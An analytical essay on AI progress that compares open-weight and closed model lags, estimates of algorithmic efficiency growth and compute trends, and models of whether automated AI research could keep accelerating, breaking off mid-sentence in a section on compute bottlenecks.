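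The most regular measurements compare closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Open-weight developers are convenient followers to track because outsiders can test their models freely. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its capabilities index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points. A change of only one month in such an average is weak evidence about the trend.

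*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, is a more detailed comparison, limited to hacking skills. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. The tasks ranged from ones requiring some technical background to ones requiring ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

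AISI also tested whether models could carry out a complete 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it was released, so its lag on this test is longer than AISI's headline range of four to seven months. This test is weaker evidence than the short tasks because AISI has few such simulations, and because a model may stall when it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill. AISI's internal tests through most of 2025 showed a lag of six to ten months, which suggests that open models have since narrowed the gap.

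Other testers get different results for the same models. Signal and Syntax reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated V4-Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind across several fields. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, and finds a much shorter lag for GLM-5.2 than CAISI's later assessment of that model does.

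| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | How much older that model was |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |

So the measured lag for a single model roughly doubles depending on the test. The shorter figures may understate how far followers are behind, because distilled models are especially prone to do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse on others. The gap between open and closed models has appeared nearly twice as large on tests with private questions as on tests with public ones. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

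Newer figures are towards the upper end. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result from 16 October 2026 that puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on an index of hacking ability. A September result puts open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Neither result shows that the lag has grown since the spring, because Epoch's four-month figure came from a broader index.

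### Changes at the top

Companies with similar amounts of compute overtake one another faster than open-weight developers catch up with them. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the capabilities index for a year and that the lead then changed hands 17 times starting in February 2024, according to a count by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI. The median model after GPT-4 held the lead for about seven weeks, and o1 held it longest, for just over three months.

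The seven-week figure doesn't measure how long knowledge takes to pass between companies. Training a large model can take longer than that, so a company that takes the lead seven weeks after its rival must usually have started work before it saw the rival's model. The count also includes cases in which a company beats its own record. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's data over a slightly different period, finds that the record has passed between companies 12 times since GPT-4. Some of these changes may not be real. For example, Epoch gives o1 a score of 142.7 and the Gemini model that followed it 144.6, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

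The count does show that no company has recently kept a lead over all its rivals for long, at least among released models.

### How much of the lag is missing knowledge

Even a follower that learned every detail of a new model on the day of its release would still have to train its own. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustration of how long that takes. A measured lag of four months could therefore be mostly training time, with only a few weeks spent learning what to do. Three months isn't a strict minimum, because followers can shorten the training by improving a model they already have instead of starting from scratch.

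They also have fewer chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (then often called Zhipu AI) combined. Epoch AI points out that these two companies still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If copying gave them everything they needed to know, they could skip most of those experiments.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate compute from knowledge statistically. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. For a model *i* with score *y* and training compute *c*, they fitted

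$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The term δ represents shared progress, and rises if all developers get better results from the same compute in later periods. The term ν is the lasting advantage of developer *j*, the "secret sauce" of the title, and ε is the remaining effect specific to the individual model. Because compute is in the same equation, each of these effects has an equivalent in compute. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so a method that doubles the odds of a correct answer has the same effect as about 7.5 times the compute.

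That happens to be the size of the shared progress they found between the first period and the last. Differences between companies were often larger. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Even within a company, and after allowing for release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th.

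At the frontier, compute mattered far more than any of this. The training compute of the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, and scale accounted for 77% of the best model's performance at the start and 88% at the end. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj reach a similar view in *Old Moats for New Models*, based on the history of other industries. They expect that neither patents nor secrecy will keep capable rivals out for long, and that control of computing facilities and private data will matter more.

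The secret-sauce study is weaker evidence about how fast knowledge spreads. Its company term is fixed for the whole period, so it captures only lasting advantages. If a company discovers a method and its rivals copy it six months later, the gain appears first in the leftover term and then in shared progress. The company term also includes the benefit of training on a stronger model's outputs, so part of one developer's secret sauce may have come from another developer. The data end two months after R1's release, which is too early to show much about how reasoning methods spread.

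The private knowledge of a company's staff is harder to measure. One informal guess is that a well-connected outside researcher working on AI safety would gain about as much from full access to a company's private information as from seeing everything that will be public or common gossip two and a half months from now. Company staff who were asked gave a similar median answer. The guess concerns knowledge that helps make AI safe, such as how companies train a model's character. A rival trying to build a better model might value other secrets more. The estimate also leaves out insiders' ability to run their own experiments on unreleased models.

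Two developers can be closer in capability than in their knowledge of methods. For example, a follower that distils a leader's model may match that model's scores without knowing how the leader achieved them.

### The age of a match and the time to catch up

The lags in the table look backwards. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index, with a score of 51. But yaroslavvb notes that Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The 3.4 months measure how long an open-weight developer took to reach 51, and they don't tell us how long one will take to reach 60. That depends on how fast the follower improves from here:

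$$\text{time to catch up with today's leader} = \frac{\text{gap in points}}{\text{follower's points per month}}$$

The measured lag equals the time an open-weight developer would need to reach the frontier's present level if progress is steady and both sides move at the same speed, but in practice the two can differ a good deal. Open models were 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace an open-weight developer would need nearly seven months to reach the frontier's present level, although the average measured lag was four months. The frontier moves in jumps, which probably explains part of the difference, and the method of averaging may explain some of the rest.

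The difference matters most if the leader has just sped up. Suppose both companies have gained one point a month for years, with the follower four months behind. The leader then gains three points a month for four months, while the follower continues at its old pace and reaches the level the leader had when it sped up. The follower's latest model still matches the leader's from four months earlier, but the follower is now 12 points behind instead of four, and needs a year at its old pace to reach the leader's current level.

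Something like this may have happened in 2026. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded when it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. GLM-5.2's four-month lag on the short tasks is relative to models from February. AISI cautions that this lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the April jumps.

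## How fast AI research is progressing now

A follower's disadvantage from a four-month lag depends on how fast the leader's efficiency doubles, but nobody can observe that doubling time directly. Testers can measure a new model's performance, and outsiders can sometimes estimate how much compute went into it, but the model's score reflects both better methods and more compute. Researchers therefore estimate how much the extra compute should have improved the score by itself and attribute the rest to algorithmic progress.

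### Efficiency as a remainder

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this in a simple way. They first combine many benchmarks into one capability score, the same approach that Epoch AI uses for its index. They then assume that the capability *C* of a model *m* rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute *F*:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b_m$$

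Here *k* is how much capability rises for a given proportional increase in compute, and *b* is the part of capability that compute doesn't account for. Better algorithms or data raise *b*.

To find *k*, they needed models that differ in compute but share a method. Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 are families of this kind, because Meta trained the models in each family with one recipe at several sizes. The average *k* across the three families was 0.168. Ho and colleagues then subtracted *k* ln *F* from the capability of each model that had set a new record, and found that the remainder grew by 0.297 a year. A developer that wanted the same rise from compute alone would have to multiply its compute every year by

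$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

So their central estimate is that efficiency grows about sixfold a year.

This estimate depends heavily on *k*. Efficiency grows fourfold a year with the slope from the Llama 2 family and twentyfold with the slope from Llama 3.1, though both calculations use the same record-setting models, release dates and compute. A smaller *k* means that extra compute contributes less, so more of the observed progress is attributed to efficiency. Including the uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1 (no progress) and 50 times a year. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result than of the others, but they saw no strong reason to exclude it.

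The remainder also includes the effects of anything else the equation omits. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Anson Ho points out in the Epoch AI post that if we read this as one month of progress, efficiency is growing by a factor of 5¹² a year, or about 240 million. A more natural reading is that the two companies had different methods at the same time. Statistical models often assume that all developers are equally efficient on a given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist, has argued that this assumption could badly distort one of Ho's earlier estimates, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

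Measures of efficiency barely capture some advances. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a series of changes to the transformer that cut the memory it needs for long texts. These changes made it practical for a model to work through a long document, but a benchmark of short questions barely reflects this benefit. Compute figures have also become less reliable. Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates for models released since 2024 are uncertain, and those are the models needed to tell whether research has sped up.

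### The estimates side by side

In an early study of image recognition, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) examined more than a hundred models and found that every nine months, better algorithms improved performance as much as doubling the compute would have.

For language models, most later work builds on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means that efficiency grew 2.8 times a year, usually rounded to 3. The study covers only pre-training, and its data end before the first reasoning models, so its result is best treated as a historical rate. A later recalculation with updated data widened the interval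 to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates efficiency growth using METR's time horizon instead of a benchmark score. In rounded figures, ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long within families of models that share a method. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Compute alone would have had to grow nearly 14-fold a year to produce that increase. It grew about fourfold, which leaves efficiency gains to account for the remaining factor of about 3.4. The full calculation puts efficiency growth at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

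METR tests finished models, so this estimate includes gains from post-training. Cunningham and colleagues list it as covering the whole training process, but Epoch AI classes it as mostly about pre-training because few developers reveal how much compute they use for post-training.

In the Epoch AI post, from February 2026, Ho gives a best guess of tenfold growth a year once all training is included, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This is his judgement after reviewing the other estimates, and he acknowledges that it could easily change. He also gets a lower estimate, of 2 to 5 times a year, from the results of OpenAI's models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On that exam, gpt-oss-20b does far better than GPT-3, though it used about as much training compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested four times a year.

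| Estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | Range | Doubling time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5–64× | 7.6 months | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–37× | 6.6 months | METR's time horizon, 2019–2025 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | 4.6 months | Record-setting models, mostly pre-training |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | 3.6 months | All training, by judgement |

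The ranges overlap almost completely, so the table doesn't show that any of these figures is better than the others. The higher estimates tend to use newer models and include more of the training process. They may be higher because progress has sped up, which Ho thinks is possible, or because the compute figures leave out more and more of the work that goes into a modern model. In the second case, the progress not explained by compute would grow even though efficiency didn't.

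If a follower stays four months behind the leader, these doubling times make the leader between about 1.4 times (at 7.6 months) and 2.2 times (at 3.6 months) as efficient as the follower.

### Why repeating a result gets cheaper so quickly

Some estimates are much higher than those in the table. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used models released between 2023 and 2025 to estimate how fast the training compute needed to reach a known capability was falling. He chose a level of capability, found the models that had each reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The compute required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, so efficiency doubled every two to three months. According to Epoch AI, Scher's overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80%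 interval from 2 to 200.

The highest figures depend partly on a few models with doubtful compute estimates. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher replied that the compute needed still fell 16- to 26-fold a year at three levels of capability that didn't involve those models. A commenter accepted this as a fair measure of how fast the compute needed for a given benchmark score is falling, but thought it overstated progress in methods, because developers tune newer models more closely to well-known tests, and because test questions leak into training data over time.

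Even a perfect measurement of this kind would probably give a higher figure than the rate of progress at the frontier. Suppose a leader uses 100 units of compute to reach a certain score first. A year later, a follower reaches the same score with 5 units, so the compute needed to match that earlier result has fallen twentyfold. Meanwhile, the leader uses another 100 units with its newest methods and gets a model that would have taken 400 units the year before, so its efficiency at the frontier has grown fourfold.

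The follower knows that the result is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. It can also focus on making a small model cheap, while the leader is trying to make a large one better and may accept a good deal of waste. Fitting a trend to the cheapest models adds to the difference, because it selects whichever developer was most efficient at each date. In Ho and colleagues' data, efficiency grew sixfold a year among models that set capability records, but about ninefold a year among the models that got the most from their compute, with estimates ranging from threefold to 40-fold.

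The frontier figure is the right one to use for the doubling time *D* of a leader's research. The catch-up figure affects how long a rival with less compute takes to follow. If a rival has a tenth of the leader's training compute, and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the rival must wait about 25 months before it can match what the leader has just done. If the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, the wait is 10 months, and at 60-fold it is less than 7.

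### New ideas, bigger computers or better data

If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have risen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho says in the Epoch AI post that the two models don't look different enough for that. Both are transformers, and although DeepSeek changed many details, it is hard to see how those changes could add up to a millionfold gain.

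In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing gains by training small language models with and without the best-known innovations of the past decade, such as new ways of encoding word position and new procedures for adjusting a model's parameters. Most of these innovations made training less than twice as efficient. Going from an LSTM to a modern transformer with all the changes gave a gain of 7.9 times, although multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7. Even with generous estimates from other papers for better data and other changes they didn't test, the total stayed below 100 times, compared with the 22,000 times that the 2024 study found over roughly the same period.

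Most of the gap closed when Gundlach and colleagues accounted for how the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. They extended the trends for both designs to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, which gave an early transformer a 352-fold advantage. Another large gain came from correcting how developers divide a training budget between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave influential advice that favoured very large models trained on comparatively little text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and data should grow together, and by 2023 this gave a further 3.7-fold gain. In total, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1 times a year. These two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

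At 10¹⁶ operations, by contrast, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give in hardware. Consistent with this pattern, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's text prediction, a small and fixed target, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

Scale also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. If a developer adopted the modern transformer, made no further algorithmic improvements, and trained a bigger model every year, its efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage increases with size. Its efficiency wouldn't grow at all relative to the transformer it started with. Some of the measured progress of the past decade may therefore come from using a few old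 ideas at larger scale. This matters for whether research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses.

The exact multiples are uncertain. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the 352-fold figure extrapolates the LSTM's trend across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs well, so careful tuning might narrow the gap. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out post-training, where developers have since made some of their largest gains.

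Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, instead credits better training data. He argues that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs vastly better because of its data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3's data included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, chosen to teach the skills that people test. Developers also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write problems and worked answers, and they build replicas of popular websites to train models on. Millidge says that he is arguing from experience and offers no detailed evidence. He proposed testing the claim by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

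Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a similar experiment. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Over the period, newer data alone made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes alone made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both together multiplied efficiency by 1.57 each year, or by about 15 over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44, so they seem to overlap, as did those from the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

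This is good evidence for Millidge's view of small models, but the result may not carry over to large ones. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity, so its training data has to be chosen carefully, while a frontier model can absorb a lot of rubbish along with the useful material. They also think that better designs mattered mainly because they stopped very large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment on small models can't measure. Their test used fairly easy questions, and different data might have done better on another test.

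Ho thinks data and scale both matter. He notes that models improved over the year before his post without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale does. To the extent that data matters, a rival needs more than published methods and enough chips to catch up, because a leader may never publish its private data.

### The growth of compute

Better methods account for only part of the growth in effective compute. The training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, doubling every 5.9 months, according to an estimate used by Gundlach and colleagues. The total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Staff numbers at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

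Much of this compute goes into research. In 2024 about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and models that the company never released. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they use to run AI systems as researchers. There is also no public record of how any leading developer's total research spending has grown, but Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's compute spending from tax filings and other estimates. They used this and OpenAI's reported plans to project that the company's compute would grow at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that.

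Because effective compute is efficiency times training compute, the yearly growth factors multiply. With efficiency growing sixfold and training compute 4.1-fold, effective compute grows about 25-fold a year. We can also combine the doubling times directly:

$$\frac{1}{D_{\text{effective}}} = \frac{1}{D_A} + \frac{1}{D_F} = \frac{1}{4.6} + \frac{1}{5.9}$$

which gives a doubling time of 2.6 months. If efficiency grows threefold a year, the answer is 3.3 months, and if it grows tenfold, 2.2 months.

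These figures probably overstate progress in the most recent period. If training compute only doubled in a year while efficiency grew sixfold, effective compute would double every 3.3 months. The calculation also treats growth in compute and growth in efficiency as separate, but the experiments on scale suggest that some efficiency gains depend on larger training runs. If developers stopped adding compute, efficiency growth would probably slow too. Training runs can't grow faster than the chip stock for long, because each run would have to use a larger share of the chips or last longer.

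Whitfill and colleagues projected the effect of a compute slowdown by assuming that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. In their projection for OpenAI, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 with the slowdown, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. The assumption rules out AI researchers speeding up the work without more compute.

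### Capability trends up to autumn 2026

Researchers can measure gains in capability without separating the effects of better methods and more compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year. They estimate that better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year if training compute had stayed fixed.

Ho and colleagues used a computer to search for a change in the pace of progress and found one in April 2024, when the frontier's yearly gain nearly doubled from 0.35 units to 0.69. The arrival of reasoning models could explain the acceleration, since they set every record after October 2024, but it began several months before OpenAI released the first of them. The estimated date may be slightly off. The method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, when they ran it on simulated data that contained none. METR's time horizon gives some support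 to a change in 2024, because its doubling time appears to have fallen from seven months to about four that year.

Later measurements of the time horizon suggest a pace at least that fast. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written after METR added longer tasks in early 2026, puts growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling time of 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, though a correction in March lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

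This speed is hard to reconcile with the older estimates of efficiency. Repeating the rounded calculation for Whitfill and colleagues' method with a time horizon that grows tenfold a year, and training compute that again grows fourfold, implies that efficiency grows about 40-fold a year. More likely, the old conversion rate between compute and time horizon no longer holds. Developers now train models heavily by trial and error on programming problems, which resemble METR's tasks. The tenfold estimate comes with a prediction that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizeable share of compute. A developer can increase a small part of its budget very quickly, but once that part is large, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget.

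METR can no longer check this prediction with its current tasks. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that take people longer than that. A model with a horizon of 20 hours and one with a horizon of 60 might look much the same, so the time horizon can't confirm or rule out an acceleration in the second half of 2026.

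The best AI models have not yet reached the top of Epoch AI's index, and their scores show no clear acceleration. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year, compared with an average of 14 since September 2024. Because the record score rises in jumps, a difference of about two points a year is weak evidence of acceleration.

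One narrower measure did rise faster than expected. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes, on tasks it must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so Astra was years ahead of their forecast. But the estimate is rough because Astra came close to the maximum score on their tasks, and a single model can't show whether the trend has changed.

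A recent acceleration could easily have gone undetected. Ho and colleagues found in simulations that their method took two to three months to detect a doubling in the pace of progress with moderately noisy data, and longer with noisier data. If the pace had doubled in August 2026, the benchmark scores available in October would barely have begun to show it.

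## Whether AI progress can keep speeding itself up

Suppose AI systems double the pace of research at a leading company and nothing else changes. With a fixed lag, the company's lead over a follower grows for a few months and then settles. The lead keeps growing if the faster research produces better AI systems, which speed up research again. This acceleration is self-sustaining if it continues without more outside inputs, such as human researchers or chips. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration driven entirely by better software, on a fixed stock of hardware. Whether either can happen depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds research effort, but improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

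### The condition for acceleration

Most work on this question starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe growth in a whole economy. Applied to AI, with *A* as algorithmic efficiency, it is

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where Ȧ is the amount by which efficiency rises per unit of time, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ describes crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work.

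The exponent β describes how much harder each further improvement is to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

If β is 0, the same team raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's yearly percentage gain halves each time efficiency quadruples.

When β is above 0, a field needs more and more researchers to keep growing at a steady rate. The term *L*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β, which means that efficiency doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research effort. This ratio is the return to research:

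$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *K*. If better methods halve the compute that an automated researcher needs, the company can run twice as many of them. The workforce is then efficiency times compute, or *L* = *AK* in suitable units, and the equation becomes

$$\dot{A} = \delta K^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate is now proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so it rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is greater than 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the automated workforce. If *r* is greater than 1, the next doubling needs less than twice the effort, so it arrives sooner.

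Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling after AI takes over lasts four months.

| Return to research, *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for the first ten doublings | Time for all doublings, however many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7% longer | 56 months | No limit |
| 1 | The same | 40 months | No limit |
| 1.2 | 7% shorter | 30 months | About five years |
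| 2 | 29% shorter | 13 months | About 14 months |

After ten doublings, a follower with a fixed four-month lag is behind by a factor of 1.4 if *r* is 0.8 and by a factor of more than 100 if *r* is 2. But *r* only determines whether research keeps speeding up, not how fast it is at the start. If *r* is 0.8 and the first doubling takes half a month instead of four months, the first ten doublings take only seven months. A leader could get far ahead in that time even though its research was slowing throughout.

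The pace also depends on β. If *r* is 1.2 but β is 1 instead of 0.5, all the doublings fit within 31 months.

When *r* is above 1, the equation gives infinite efficiency at a definite date, which nobody takes literally. The equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so a large, sudden increase in automated researchers produces a large, sudden increase in progress. Ho and Whitfill object in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025) that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. They would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current state of the technology limits how much extra researchers can add at any one time, but it is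 harder to fit to data.

Some improvements also have a ceiling. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the code that runs a model's calculations uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, so better code can at most double the speed of those calculations. The infinity shows only that the equation stops applying at some point, and the number of doublings before that point can't be calculated from *r*.

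### Estimates of the return to research

If growth has been steady, we can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the whole US economy as an example. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15% a year, so *r* was about 0.27, which means that each doubling of productivity took nearly four doublings of research effort.

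Software seems to give better returns. Erdil and colleagues also studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They used the known effect of extra computing time on its chess rating to convert rating gains into efficiency gains, with about 99 points counting as one doubling of efficiency. They estimated *r* at 0.83. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12 from their standard error.

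For AI itself, most central estimates of *r* are above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from the eight-month doubling time for pre-training efficiency. The amount of text a model could process per dollar doubled about every four months, but some of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose a six-month doubling time for the efficiency of both training and running a model. They concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than research effort, which they measured by the number of human researchers. Tadepalli gives their range for *r* as 1 to 4.

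Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers and estimated an *r* of 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09). But counting only papers on language models leaves out work that spills over from other fields. For example, the transformer uses "residual connections", which were heavily inspired by research on computer vision. Counting more of this outside work could raise *r*, because research effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies.

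They also measured research effort using OpenAI's inputs after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. Giving compute two thirds of the weight, they found that research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew about threefold a year, which makes *r* about 0.96. Changing only the measure of research effort therefore moves the estimate for language models from well above 1 to slightly below it.

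More seriously, dividing one growth rate by another gives an equally plausible answer whether or not the research caused the progress. Erdil and colleagues ran a statistical test on the American data and could not rule out that their measure of research effort had no effect on productivity. The two had grown so smoothly together that 67 years of data carried about as much information for telling λ and β apart as three independent observations. Data on AI are usually poorer, since many studies give only one average growth rate for efficiency. An *r* of 1.2 from such data is weak evidence that the true value is above 1.

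### When AI can do only part of the research

The condition *r* > 1 assumes that AI can do every research task and that more copies can make up for less skill. Taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli, who works at the research institute GovAI, finds this implausible. His model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks.

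A software intelligence explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, a company gets vast amounts of work done on the tasks that AI can do, but overall progress is limited by how fast its human staff can do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks without doing any more work in total.

Each kind of progress has its own return to research, and both returns must exceed 1 for AI progress to keep speeding itself up. For efficiency, Tadepalli pools four estimates to get growth of about 2.5-fold a year. He divides the logarithm of this rate by the logarithm of growth in the number of staff, which is about 2.4-fold a year. The result is a return of 1.07, just above the threshold.

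Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he estimates capability from METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and that research tasks vary in length in the same way as 96 tasks in METR's collection. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that people still do. After removing the part of the horizon's growth that came from extra compute, he gets a return of 3.45. This comfortable-looking figure depends on the assumption that a small collection of mostly software tasks represents all AI research.

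Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range that covered the published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the runs. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and describe the past. A more useful finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of runs. No run produced an explosion when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, but 85% did when it was in the fastest fifth.

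Even the 1.07 may be too high, because it counts only staff as research effort. If we use the 3.2-fold growth that Ho and Whitfill found for OpenAI's staff and compute together, the efficiency return falls to about 0.8. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out experimental compute, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. On the other hand, the model cannot represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, because it treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only a gain in efficiency on that task.

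### Whether experiments hold research back

Automated researchers need to test their ideas, and on a fixed stock of chips they can't run ever more experiments. This objection is strong if labour and experimental compute are complements, like drivers and lorries, so that more of one is of little use without the other. It is much weaker if they are substitutes, because researchers with more time to think can then manage with fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the whole range with a standard formula for research effort:

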